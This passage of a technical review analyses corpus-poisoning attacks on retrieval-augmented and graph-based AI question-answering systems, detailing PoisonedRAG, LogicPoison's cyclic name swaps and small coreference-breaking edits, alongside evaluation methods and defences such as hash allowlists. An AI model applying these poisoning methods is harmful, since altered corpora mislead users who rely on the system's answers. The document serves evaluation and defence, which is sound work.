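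One attack added PoisonedRAG-style passages. The other added passages designed to create rival relations in the graph, much like those in *GraphRAG under Fire*. Both added five passages per question. An attack counted as successful only if, in at least two of three runs, the answer contained the false value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal.

The ordinary passages succeeded on 33 questions (22%) and the graph attack on 22 (15%). Yingyan He had predicted that the graph attack would do better. The result doesn't support this, but it doesn't establish that the ordinary passages work better either. On 20 questions only the ordinary passages succeeded, and on nine only the graph attack did, a difference that is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

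The scoring rule mattered more than the choice of attack. The correct value was missing from about 61% of answers with the ordinary passages and about 51% with the graph attack. Xiao and colleagues count any missing true answer as a success, and by that definition both attacks would have looked several times as effective.

Yingyan He also planted three false notices announcing that a 2026 amendment had changed a value. All 18 answers presented the false value as current. None counted as a success, because each answer also quoted the correct value as the old rule. DenialRAG's scoring, which requires only the false answer, would have counted all 18.

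Neither main attack edited an existing document, so the study can't show how a swapped value would compare. It does point to one obstacle that a swap can avoid, which is competition from the genuine guidance. Even with one ordinary passage per question, the system retrieved that passage every time, yet the attack succeeded in only 16% of answers in one half of the test and 11% in the other, so search rank clearly wasn't the problem. The genuine guidance was also in the corpus, and the model often used it. If an attacker had replaced the value in the guidance itself, and no other page repeated the correct one, the model would have had only its parametric knowledge to contradict the false value.

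The most effective defence in the study also works differently against the two tactics. It prioritises documents on an approved list, which records a hash of each file (a short code that changes if the contents change). This cut the graph attack's success rate from 16% to 2% without any refusals. The list excludes added passages whatever they contain, but it exposes a swapped name only if someone recorded the hash before the swap. If the supplier altered the file before delivery, the false version is the one on the approved list.

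The list also has to be applied before indexing. In a follow-up test with a genuine amendment that was not on the list, the filter removed the amendment's text chunks, but its wording still reached the model through the graph's descriptions on 14 of 16 questions.

### Deciding which tactic a system is exposed to

Anyone who can replace a name on a page can usually add a false passage to it too. To find out who can add or overwrite documents, an evaluator should check each source's actual permissions and edit logs, since written policy is often out of date.

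If both are possible, the next step is to find out how many documents contain each important fact. The evaluator can take about twenty real user questions, look at what the system retrieves, and count the independent pages that support each answer. If only one page supports an answer, a single swap can remove the correct answer from the corpus, so that page deserves the closest protection. If several pages support it, an attacker who can change only one of them faces the same competition from genuine text as an attacker who adds a passage.

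The attacker's likely aim matters too. Someone who wants to promote a particular product or change a payment detail needs the system to give a specific false answer. They can get it by adding a passage or by making a swap on the page that states the fact. An attacker who only wants to make the system unreliable doesn't need to choose the answers and could swap names across many pages.

A direct trial can settle much of the remaining doubt. The evaluator makes three private copies of the corpus, leaves one clean, replaces a name in the second and adds a false passage to the third, then asks the system the same questions several times with each copy. The evaluator records whether each answer contains the false name, the true name, both or neither, and whether the system refused. Those counts give the success rate under any of the definitions above, with the clean copy as the baseline.

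## Swapping names across a whole corpus: the LogicPoison experiments

LogicPoison, an attack by Xiao and colleagues, swaps many names at once throughout a corpus. It mainly targets GraphRAG, which answers questions by following links between entities. Xiao and colleagues therefore reasoned that wrong links would do more harm than extra false text. In their tests, the attack removed most of the correct answers. Their explanation, that it breaks up the graph, is much less convincing than the result itself.

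### How the attack chooses and swaps names

The attack first looks for hubs, meaning entities with many links to others. The attacker cannot see the graph, so Xiao and colleagues use frequency as a stand-in. Software labels the named entities in every document and counts

f(e, τ) = the number of documents that contain the name e with type τ.

Within each type, the attack selects the top 5% of names by this count. This step needs no language model.

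Frequent names may not cover a question about something obscure, so the attack also selects names that specific questions depend on. A language model lists the entities needed at each step of reasoning through a question, using only the question's wording and without answering it. The software then keeps the listed names that occur in the corpus.

The attack then pools the two selections and groups the names by type. If a type has m names in the order e_1, …, e_m, each name gives way to the one before it, and the first gives way to the last:

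π(e_i) = e_{i−1} for 1 < i ≤ m, and π(e_1) = e_m.

With the list Korr, Reld, Velin, every "Korr" becomes "Velin", every "Reld" becomes "Korr" and every "Velin" becomes "Reld". Xiao and colleagues claim that this cyclic permutation changes every selected name to another of the same type, and that it is reversible because no two names receive the same replacement. The first claim has a small exception, because a name that is alone in its list does not change. The questions and the expected answers keep the original names.

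In the bridge corpus, the hubs are the two designers, because each is on two pages and every other name is on one. The question "Where was the designer of the Orlen Bridge born?" contributes only "Orlen Bridge", because it doesn't name Marta Velin, who connects the bridge to the town. The prompt lets the model list a description such as "the designer of the Orlen Bridge", but the check against names in the corpus should discard it. As written, this step mostly finds the names where the reasoning starts, not the bridges between reasoning steps that Xiao and colleagues say it finds.

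### Results beside PoisonedRAG

The tests used 500 questions from each of three public sets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA (2Wiki) and MuSiQue, whose questions need facts from more than one passage. The answering models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-32B, all well behind current models. One of the four systems was plain RAG. The other three build graphs but use them differently:

- Microsoft GraphRAG answers from summaries of communities in the graph.
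- HippoRAG 2 ranks passages by their connections to the question's entities and has a language model discard irrelevant triples.
- GFM-RAG searches the graph with a neural network trained on 60 other knowledge graphs.

These are the attack success rates with GPT-4o-mini, with PoisonedRAG first and LogicPoison second:

| System | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 61.8% / 92.0% | 64.4% / 90.0% | 64.0% / 99.2% |
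| Microsoft GraphRAG | 66.8% / 78.4% | 58.6% / 78.4% | 59.6% / 91.4% |
| GFM-RAG | 71.6% / 81.0% | 57.2% / 71.6% | 70.0% / 92.6% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 68.0% / 73.6% | 74.8% / 82.8% | 67.2% / 90.2% |

LogicPoison scored 2.6 to 52 points higher in all 36 combinations of question set, model and system. Its lead was often smallest on HippoRAG 2.

The attack hurt plain RAG most in eight of the nine combinations of question set and model. Xiao and colleagues call its success against plain RAG surprising, and it seriously undermines their explanation, since plain RAG has no graph to damage. Their results also fit poorly with the finding in *GraphRAG under Fire* that older attacks become much less effective on graph systems. In their experiments, PoisonedRAG did slightly better against all three graph systems than against plain RAG on HotpotQA, and results on the other two question sets were mixed.

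In an ablation on 2Wiki, each way of selecting names worked alone, and combining the two worked best. Selecting by frequency would suit an attacker who doesn't know what users will ask. In a separate test on plain RAG, selecting more than the top 5% of names added little. Neither test included a control that swapped the same number of randomly chosen names, so we can't tell from them whether choosing hubs matters.

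LogicPoison also took less time and fewer tokens to prepare. Averaged over the three question sets, it took 1,406 seconds and 75 model tokens per question, compared with 6,607 seconds and 594 tokens for PoisonedRAG. Selection by frequency took only 125 of LogicPoison's 1,406 seconds and used no tokens.

The same comparison lists zero injected tokens for LogicPoison and 296,813 for PoisonedRAG. These figures are accurate but omit how many existing names LogicPoison overwrote. Frequent names appear in many documents, so the attack may alter a large part of the corpus. Xiao and colleagues describe the changes as small but don't report how many documents or mentions were affected.

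The two attacks also require very different access. PoisonedRAG only adds passages, whereas LogicPoison's attacker has to rewrite every document that contains a selected name. The supplier of an imported dataset could do that, but someone who can edit only a few Wikipedia pages couldn't. The table therefore compares an attacker with full control of the text to one with very little, so LogicPoison's lead doesn't show that swapping names is the better tactic for an attacker who could do either.

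### Rephrasing the question

Xiao and colleagues tested a user-side defence in which a language model rewrites the question before the system searches. Developers use such paraphrasing against attacks hidden in a prompt, because rewording can break the malicious text. The researchers generated five versions of each question and ran them on Microsoft GraphRAG and GFM-RAG with GPT-4o-mini. The attack's success rate, as judged by a language model, never fell by more than one point. On HotpotQA it stayed at 92.2% for Microsoft GraphRAG and went from 78.0% to 77.8% for GFM-RAG.

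This is expected, because a paraphrase such as "In which town was the Orlen Bridge's designer born?" still names the Orlen Bridge, and the documents are still false. Paraphrasing might help against an added passage tuned to one wording of a question, but a swapped name doesn't depend on the wording. A perplexity check also detected almost none of the altered text.

### How much of the success rate is damage

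Because LogicPoison counts as successful whenever the true answer is missing, its success rates include questions the system would have got wrong anyway. A "naive" comparison attack, which only plants a copy of the question and makes no false claim, still scored between 18.0% and 20.8% on 2Wiki with every model and both graph systems tested. Most of those successes are probably ordinary errors, so this range gives a rough estimate of how many such questions there are.

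The true baseline may be higher. *LinearRAG* (2025), which introduces another graph system, tested several of the same systems on clean text with GPT-4o-mini, and counted how often the true answer appeared in the output. It used 1,000 questions per set, a different embedding model and five retrieved passages instead of ten, so the match is only approximate. Subtracting LogicPoison's success rates from 100% gives comparable figures after the attack:

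| Answers containing the truth | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no documents | 38.9% | 36.3% | 13.6% |
| Plain RAG, clean | 55.7% | 48.6% | 26.1% |
| Plain RAG, LogicPoison | 8.0% | 10.0% | 0.8% |
| GFM-RAG, clean | 62.7% | 66.8% | 29.9% |
| GFM-RAG, LogicPoison | 19.0% | 28.4% | 7.4% |
| HippoRAG 2, clean | 62.9% | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| HippoRAG 2, LogicPoison | 26.4% | 17.2% | 9.8% |

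On MuSiQue, plain RAG missed the true answer about 74% of the time before any attack, so the attack accounts for about 25 points of the 99.2% in LogicPoison's results. The attack's highest scores come from the question set where plain RAG already made the most errors.

Even so, if the clean figures are about right, the attack removed between 57% and 97% of the correct answers, depending on the system and question set. In all nine cases, the poisoned system also did worse than GPT-4o-mini with no documents at all. Lost information alone can't easily explain this, because the model could have answered from memory. Either it relied on the false text or it refused to answer when the documents didn't help, and the success rate doesn't show which.

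PoisonedRAG's scores are harder to explain. On MuSiQue with GPT-4o-mini, it scored 64.0% against plain RAG, 70.0% against GFM-RAG and 67.2% against HippoRAG 2, but in *LinearRAG* the same systems missed the true answer 73.9%, 70.1% and 69.0% of the time without any poisoning. Taken literally, these figures mean the attack had no effect or even improved accuracy. Perhaps the two experiments differed more than their descriptions suggest. Xiao and colleagues may also have scored PoisonedRAG by its original rule, which requires the attacker's chosen answer to appear. Their paper gives no sign of that, but it would make the comparison unfair to PoisonedRAG.

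Zou and colleagues reported much higher rates for PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA, 93% to 99% across eight models under that stricter rule, than the 51% to 62% Xiao and colleagues found for the same attack on plain RAG. This is probably partly because Xiao and colleagues retrieved ten passages per question instead of five, which leaves room for genuine text if they also planted five.

Park, Le and Cooper (2026), in *Hop-Decayed Influence*, used a different measure, which counts an attack as successful only if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. By this measure, PoisonedRAG scored 80.7% on Microsoft GraphRAG with HotpotQA, compared with 66.8% in Xiao and colleagues' test. The two experiments differ in other ways too, and Yingyan He notes that each graph attack has its own testbed and success criterion. Still, the higher score suggests that Xiao and colleagues compared LogicPoison with a weak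 version of PoisonedRAG.

The gap between PoisonedRAG and LogicPoison also depends on the scoring method. Xiao and colleagues report scores from both word matching and a language model judge. With Qwen-3-32B on GFM-RAG and HotpotQA, word matching gave PoisonedRAG 71.6% and LogicPoison 76.6%, a gap of five points. The judge gave PoisonedRAG 35.0% and LogicPoison 76.8%, a gap of almost 42 points.

Word matching can also err in the other direction. On 2Wiki, LogicPoison's success rate against Microsoft GraphRAG with GPT-4o-mini was 78.4% under word matching and 95.6% under the judge. The system's answers probably often mentioned the true name without giving it as the answer. For example, a wrong answer about which of two bridges is older may well name both.

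### Why a complete renaming leaves the graph intact

Xiao and colleagues support their explanation with results from network science, which show that removing a few hubs breaks many real networks into pieces. They argue that poisoning the most frequent names does similar damage to a graph built from text.

The bridge corpus is small enough to check this by hand. The reasoning that follows is not in their paper. Suppose an attacker exchanges the two designers on all four pages:

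> The Orlen Bridge was designed by Ines Korr.
> Ines Korr was born in Tarsk.
> The Dova Bridge was designed by Marta Velin.
> Marta Velin was born in Pelm.

Every sentence is now false, but the Orlen Bridge still leads to Tarsk. A user who asks who designed it gets the wrong name, while a user who asks where its designer was born gets the right town. Other swaps give different results:

| Names exchanged | Where | Birthplace of the Orlen Bridge's designer |
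|---|---|---|
| Designers | All pages | Tarsk (correct) |
| Designers | The two bridge pages only | Pelm |
| Designers | The two biographies only | Pelm |
| Bridges | All pages | Pelm |
| Towns | All pages | Pelm |
| Bridges and towns | All pages | Tarsk (correct) |

The designers are the hubs here, and exchanging them everywhere is one of only two swaps in the table that don't change the answer. In the other, the bridges and the towns both change and the two errors cancel out, which would rarely happen with longer lists of names.

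The rule behind the table is short. Let F be the chain of facts that leads from the name in the question, q, to the answer, so that F(Orlen Bridge) = Tarsk. After a complete one-to-one renaming π, the text that now carries the name q is the text once written about π⁻¹(q), and the answer at the end of its chain has a new name too. The system therefore finds

F′(q) = π(F(π⁻¹(q))).

The names in the middle of the chain don't affect the final answer. If π changes neither q nor the true answer, the system still finds the right answer, however many hubs the attacker has swapped. If π changes q, the system follows a genuine chain for a different entity.

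The graph's structure does not change. An entity with a hundred links still has a hundred under its new name, and every path is as long as before. If the matrix A records which entities are linked, a complete renaming only reorders its rows and columns, giving PAPᵀ for some permutation matrix P, which has the same eigenvalues as A.

Part of the paper's argument is about the largest eigenvalue, which Xiao and colleagues treat as a measure of how well information spreads through the graph. They estimate its change with a formula that is valid only for small changes to A. For a complete renaming, the formula can indicate a drop even though the eigenvalue does not change. Their argument from removing hubs does not follow, because a renamed hub is still in the graph.

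Gu and colleagues relied on this property when they renamed the entities in part of Wikidata. The 161,000 renamed facts form exactly the same graph as the originals, and the questions remain answerable because they use the new names too. LogicPoison renames entities only in the documents. A simpler explanation of its results is that users ask about the Orlen Bridge and receive facts about some other structure, which would also account for the damage to plain RAG.

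Coarse entity types could cause many of the refusals. The usual label for facilities covers both airports and bridges, so the text now headed "Orlen Bridge" may describe an airport and name no designer. A system that answers only from its documents would then output "I don't know", which would count as a successful attack.

A follow-up experiment could test this explanation by translating the questions and expected answers with the same mapping π. If the attack had exchanged the two bridges, the translated question would ask about the Dova Bridge, and the expected answer would be Tarsk. Accuracy should largely recover if the graph is intact and stay low if the attack has broken it. Some loss would be normal either way, since Gu and colleagues found that models do worse on renamed material, even with retrieval, when memorized knowledge no longer helps.

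### When the renaming is incomplete

The real experiments probably did not rename everything consistently. LogicPoison treats each spelling as a separate name, so "Marta Velin" and "Velin" are two entries in the list of people and may receive different replacements. If "Marta Velin" is frequent enough to be selected and "Velin" is not, "Velin" stays in the text. The graph may then split one person into two entities, with the bridge attached to the first and the birthplace to the second. The recogniser can also miss a name or give it different types on different pages. Any of these errors makes the renaming partial, which can break a chain in the middle.

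Another problem is that the paper's pseudocode goes through the selected names one at a time, replacing every mention of each in the text as altered so far. Suppose the list of designers is Korr, Velin. The first step changes every "Ines Korr" to "Marta Velin", so all four pages name Velin. The second step changes every "Marta Velin" to "Ines Korr". In the resulting text, Korr designed both bridges and was born in both towns, and Velin no longer appears.

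With a longer list, the outcome depends on the order of replacement. If the program works from the first name to the last, only two entities end up sharing a name. If it works from the last to the first, all the selected names of that type become the same name, which would wreck the graph. Replacing all the names in a single pass, as the paper's formula implies, avoids the problem. The code is public, so anyone reproducing the results should check which method it uses. Counting the distinct names before and after is a quick test, because a one-to-one renaming leaves the number unchanged.

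A success rate of 92% could therefore come from questions whose own names now refer to something else, from chains broken by missed mentions, or from merged entities. The published results do not separate these causes. An evaluator who repeats the experiment on a private copy should separately test swapping names in the questions, names in the answers, and names that link the two, each with complete and partial replacement.

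### Changing a few words instead

An attacker can affect a graph system without rewriting the whole corpus. Wen and colleagues tested two attacks that edit existing text. One targets particular questions and the other targets the graph as a whole, but neither is purely a name swap.

The targeted attack starts from an entity in the question. It looks for a community in the graph where that entity is well connected and the summary is short, so that a small edit can change much of what the model reads. It then ranks the text chunks about the entity and its immediate neighbours by their importance in the graph, their similarity to the question and their emotional tone. A language model rewrites the top few, altering facts or tone. Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the system's graph, so the attacker would presumably have to build a copy from the same documents.

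The experiments used *The Little Prince* and Wikipedia's pages about the 2007–2008 financial crisis and Japan's asset price bubble. A language model judged whether the system gave the poisoned answer. The success rates were 93.1%, 89.5% and 91.2%, respectively, compared with about 70% for PoisonedRAG. Rewriting one chunk per question gave a 55.8% success rate, and rewriting three gave 91.2%. Each document had only 20 to 30 questions, so one question changes the rate by three to five percentage points and the differences between documents mean little. The paper's "Naive Swap" baseline averaged 16%, but it only inserts emotionally charged words, so it is not evidence about swapping names.

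The second attack does not require a question. It weakens the wording a system uses to recognize that two mentions refer to the same thing, for example by replacing a pronoun with a vague phrase or altering the form of a name. In the bridge corpus, one such edit would change the second sentence to "The engineer was born in Tarsk". The sentence would still be true, but nothing would connect it to Velin. The graph-building model may then create a separate entity called "the engineer", which would break the chain from the bridge to Tarsk.

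This cut the share of correct answers from 95% to 50% on Microsoft GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Replacing words with synonyms reduced it only to 85% on both systems. The largest edit changed 60 words, which Wen and colleagues report as under 0.05% of the text.

That percentage is probably too low. The reported word count for *The Little Prince* is 94,496, but English translations have roughly 17,000 words, so the figure looks like a count of characters. If the other documents were measured the same way, the share of words changed was five or six times larger, or about a quarter of one percent, which is still very small.

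The attack appeared to change the graph's structure. For a Wikipedia page on the Russo-Ukrainian War, Microsoft GraphRAG extracted 347 entities from the clean text and 327 from the altered text, but only 56% of the original entities and 28% of the original links remained. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation, since a language model can extract different entities from the same text on different runs. Wen and colleagues compare the altered graph with only one clean graph. A second graph built from the same clean text would have shown how much the graph changes without an attack.

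The results fit the hub argument better than LogicPoison's do, because splitting one well-connected entity into several removes paths from the graph, while a complete renaming keeps them all. The results also make the threat relevant to more systems, because editing a few sentences on one page requires far less access than rewriting a whole corpus.

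## How far altered documents change what models say

A single success rate combines outcomes that affect users differently. If the Orlen Bridge page wrongly names Ines Korr as the designer, a model that refuses to name the designer inconveniences users, while one that confidently answers "Ines Korr" misinforms them. Evaluators should therefore count these outcomes separately.

### Counting the answers

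In the usual method, set out by Longpre and colleagues, testers first ask questions using the clean documents and keep only the questions the model answers correctly. They then swap the names, ask again, and sort the new answers into the original answer, the substituted answer and anything else. Longpre and colleagues had no category for refusals, but current models refuse often enough that the test needs one. If the answer depends on a second page, the substituted answer is whatever follows from the altered text, such as Pelm for the birthplace of the bridge's designer.

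Their memorisation ratio summarises the first two counts:

memorisation ratio = original / (original + substituted)

Suppose 100 questions pass the first step on each of two systems, and the same swaps then produce these answers:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 20 | 4 |
| Substituted answer | 50 | 10 |
| Other answer | 18 | 6 |
| Refusal | 12 | 80 |
| Memorisation ratio | 20 / 70 = 29% | 4 / 14 = 29% |

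The ratio is only useful alongside the four counts, because it is equal for both systems even though System A repeats the false answer five times as often. If every missing true answer counts as a success, as in LogicPoison's scoring, the attack scores 80% on A and 96% on B, which makes B look worse even though it is the cautious system.

Some answers would change without any tampering, so the test also needs controls. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave models three passages with each question they had answered correctly without documents. When all three passages were false, GPT-4o got 57% of these questions wrong and Llama-3.1-8B got 56% wrong. With three unaltered passages retrieved from Wikipedia, they got 38% and 42% wrong, so the false text accounts for about 19 and 15 percentage points.

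Another good control is a harmless edit, such as replacing a name with another true name for the same entity. When Longpre and colleagues did this to answers, the model gave an answer matching neither name at least 15% of the time. In a sample of 40 such answers, 40% were versions of the original name that strict word matching had missed. An evaluator could change "Marta Velin" to "M. Velin" throughout a private copy, see how many answers change, and read those answers before counting them as errors.

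### Early experiments with one passage

Longpre and colleagues mostly tested T5, a 2019 model that they trained to answer questions from a single passage. When the passage contradicted the original answer, T5 kept that answer up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions and up to 75% of the time after training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories.

The memorisation ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had also appeared in the training questions, compared with 1.5% on the other test questions. For answers that had appeared in training, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

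When a name replaced a date or number in the document, the model still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. It was more likely to repeat the replacement when the original answer was a person, place or organisation, even if the replacement was the wrong type. Matching the type therefore helps an attacker most with dates and numbers.

When the original answer was a person familiar from training, the model also repeated a popular replacement more often than a little-known one. The names that worked best on this model might therefore have been less suitable for deceiving a human reader.

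### Altering some passages and leaving others

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, objected that real systems read many passages. They tested Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which combines up to 100 retrieved passages before it writes an answer. When they replaced the answer in every passage, FiD gave the original answer 2.4% of the time on Natural Questions and the substitute 64.5% of the time, a memorisation ratio of 3.6%. On TriviaQA the ratio was 8.5%. The earlier reliance on memory therefore seems to have come largely from training on one passage, which often lacked the answer. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that models trained with poorer retrieval relied more on memory.

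Chen and colleagues then tried partial substitution. On average, the true answer appeared in 16.7 of the 100 passages for each question, and they altered a random share of those. These are the results for questions whose answers had not appeared in the training questions:

| Answer-bearing passages altered | Original answer | Substituted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% | 10% |
| 50% | 46% | 28% |
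| 75% | 22% | 49% |
| 100% | 0% | 68% |

With half the passages altered, the model gave the original answer for 52% of all the Natural Questions items Chen and colleagues kept, and the substituted answer for 25%. They conclude that the model uses its parametric knowledge to break ties. That can't easily explain the table, where the model favoured the original answer when half the passages contained it but never gave it when none did.

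The original name may have fitted its passages better. The replacements matched only a coarse type, and one made "Heartbreak Hotel" the team the Lions played on Thanksgiving. When Chen and colleagues instead used answers that were correct under another reading of the question, the memorisation ratio at 50% fell from about 62% to 55% for unfamiliar answers. The 55% figure comes from only about 100 questions, so it is weak support for this explanation. If the explanation is right, an attacker who chooses names carefully would do better than the results in the table.

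The attacker's choice of passages matters as much as the number altered. Altering a random quarter of the passages changed about 8% of answers, but altering the quarter that ranked highest for the question changed about 30%. When Chen and colleagues altered every passage except the one that most influenced the model, the model still gave the original answer more often than the substitute (41% against 33%). A few highly ranked pages therefore deserve more protection than many lower-ranked ones.

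FiD was also much more sensitive to names than to the words around them. When Chen and colleagues negated every sentence that gave the answer, changing "won" to "did not win", FiD still gave the old answer 71% of the time. It mostly copied a suitable name from the text, regardless of what the sentence meant. Swapping names is therefore unusually effective against such a system, although current models handle negation better.

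The model's confidence gave almost no indication that passages had been altered. On Natural Questions, confidence in the correct answer fell in 48% of cases when a quarter of the passages were altered and in 52% when all of them were. Evaluators who want to use a confidence score to detect altered passages should first check that it responds to name swaps at all.

### Altering whole articles

An attacker is more likely to edit an article than a scattered set of passages. Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, used Longpre and colleagues' software to alter between 1 and 100 Wikipedia articles for each question. They tested FiD and ATLAS, a later system trained together with its retriever, on questions that each had answered correctly from clean text. The share still answered correctly was:

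| Articles altered | Natural Questions, FiD | Natural Questions, ATLAS | TriviaQA, FiD | TriviaQA, ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 69.4% | 87.0% | 91.6% |
| 10 | 9.3% | 24.3% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 7.8% | 13.8% | 29.3% |

Altering one article halved FiD's accuracy on Natural Questions but lowered it by only 13 points on TriviaQA. Weller and colleagues found many more passages containing the answer for TriviaQA, so more passages with the correct answer probably remained after the first article was altered. All the questions concern fairly well-known subjects, which Wikipedia tends to mention on several pages.

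The systems read only 100 passages, so altering 100 articles should have left no true answer in them. Weller and colleagues examined 20 TriviaQA questions that FiD still got right. In 13 cases, including a question about which country contains Dubrovnik, the answer came from parametric knowledge. In the other seven, the substitution software had missed a form of the name, which stayed in the text. Searching for leftover forms before repeating this test would prevent failed swaps from being mistaken for resistance.

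### Recent models on facts they know

Altered documents can still mislead newer models, even though these models remember far more than older ones and can tell the user that a document looks wrong. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a test by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that relied on its parametric knowledge, but 33.7% when a plausible document contradicted that knowledge.

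Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on questions about health, economics and psychology. They kept 86 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a document supporting a wrong answer, without being told the answer was wrong. Each of the five models then received the question with this document and had to choose an answer and justify it.

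In most cases, the models chose the document's answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open-weight models. Luo and colleagues also tested two older sets of false documents. Across all of these tests, only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. The researchers call the most common failure "silent adoption", where the model follows the document without mentioning a problem. In "flagged adoption", which was most noticeable in Gemini and Qwen, the model points out the conflict but follows the document anyway.

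The conflict was mentioned more often in the reasoning of Gemini and the two open-weight models than in their answers. A user who sees only the answer would miss the warnings in the reasoning. An evaluator should record both the name the answer gives and whether it mentions a conflict, because an answer that gives Korr but adds that other sources credit Velin does less harm than one that gives only Korr. The evaluator should also check the reasoning if the system exposes it.

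Luo and colleagues then embedded the false documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task, and it corrected the error more often than the other models did, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. All five models warned less often as the documents became more plausible, from nearly every response for the least plausible to about a quarter for the most plausible. A page with one swapped name is likely to be highly plausible because everything else on it is genuine. The models also occasionally reported conflicts in accurate documents, so evaluators should count warnings on the clean corpus as well.

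These documents argue for the false answer at some length, whereas a document with a swapped name only states it. The swap may therefore be less persuasive to a model that has learned the correct answer. *Three Regimes* compares Longpre and colleagues' substitutions with a later experiment in which models followed fluent, purpose-written counter-evidence 96% of the time, and attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The later experiment also used newer models, so evidence quality is only a partial explanation.

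*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-30B on 995 questions that it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Misleading context, such as simulated peers who agree on a wrong name, cut its accuracy to 33.8%. Repeating a question many times is therefore a poor way to test whether a model will keep its answer when the context is misleading.

A better predictor was whether the model also knew related facts. For Marta Velin, an evaluator would ask the model about her birthplace, her other bridges and the people she worked with. When simulated peers gave a wrong answer, Qwen3-30B lost 17.6 points of accuracy on the third or so of facts whose related facts it knew best, and 28.8 points on the third whose related facts it knew least. The version trained to reason at length lost 11.3 and 22.6 points, and it tended to abstain when its related knowledge was patchy.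 Xu and colleagues exclude refusals when they calculate accuracy, so part of the reasoning model's advantage may come from declining questions it would have got wrong.

### Obscure and private facts

A model can resist a false document only if it learned the correct fact in training. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that large models follow coherent documents even when the documents contradict what the models learned, and do so more when that learned knowledge is weak. A model has no learned knowledge of a company's supplier list or the fictional Orlen Bridge with which to contradict a document.

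An evaluator can separate these cases by first asking each question without any documents. If the model answers correctly, the fact is in its parametric knowledge, and the memorisation ratio measures how far that knowledge protects it from the swap. If it doesn't answer correctly but gives the original answer after the swap, that answer must have come from another document, an incomplete swap or a lucky guess. Combining the two groups of questions can make a system look safe because the test questions were about famous people, even though its users mostly ask about internal records.

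Private facts are where agents that search have had trouble. *DRNOISE* (2026) gives agents 100 tasks about invented business records, such as finding which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. No single record states the answer, but two separate sets of records lead to it. The test then adds one ordinary-looking document that directly states a wrong answer. Four models did well before the addition:

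| Model | Correct, clean records | Correct, false document added | Correct answers that became the planted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |

In all 100 of the GPT-5.4 agent's runs with the false document, the search also returned at least one genuine record that supported the right answer. But the average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of runs in which the agent retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16. When it received all the records at once, along with the false document, it got 91 of the 100 tasks right. This suggests that it could work out the answer from the records but usually stopped searching too soon.

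*DRNOISE* tests an added document, not an altered one, but one of its variations suggests what a swap would do. In a single run, GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer on 68 of the 81 tasks it had solved before (84%). That fell to 29 of 81 (36%) when a genuine report also stated the right answer directly. The lower rate roughly corresponds to adding a false page to a corpus that already has a direct true one, and the higher rate to swapping the name on the only page that states the answer directly. Confirming the size of the gap would take an experiment with real swaps.

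Instructions to check the evidence helped more when they were specific. Telling GPT-5.4 in general terms to verify what it found raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Telling it to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised the score to 64 or 67, depending on the wording. The specific instruction suits this attack because the false claim is always in a summary. It would do little against someone who had changed a supplier's name in the records themselves.

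Commercial research tools have the same weakness. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested Gemini Deep Research and two open systems with documents supporting false conclusions. Language models consistently classified these documents as misleading when asked to verify them, but the research systems could still adopt the false conclusions in their reports. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A model's ability to recognise a misleading document when asked is therefore weak evidence that an agent will recognise it during a long task.

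### Training on altered text

Training can make a model more likely to repeat a swapped name from a document it is given later. To stop models from ignoring their documents, Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to T5's training data and trained it to give the answer in the passage. For familiar answers, the memorisation ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%, and accuracy on genuine questions with unfamiliar answers rose by 7 points. But the same training would make a model more vulnerable to a poisoned corpus, since it removes most of the remaining resistance to substituted names. Ju and colleagues built a dataset for this kind of training. It records the original answer, the substitute and the entity type for every item, so an evaluator can use it to compare models before and after the training.

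An attacker may instead want the model to learn the false fact itself. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied what small models learn from training data that contain both true and false answers. The main corpora held 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were either random or all produced by a single false rule for each type of problem.

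An earlier version of the paper made stronger claims, which Krestnikov withdrew after finding a flaw in the usual measurement. Suppose 20 training pages name the designer of the Orlen Bridge, ten of them correctly, and the other ten each give a different wrong name. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives Velin a probability of 50% and each wrong name 5%. Velin beats every rival in a one-to-one comparison, although the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with all the possible false ones together:

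share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over every possible false answer)

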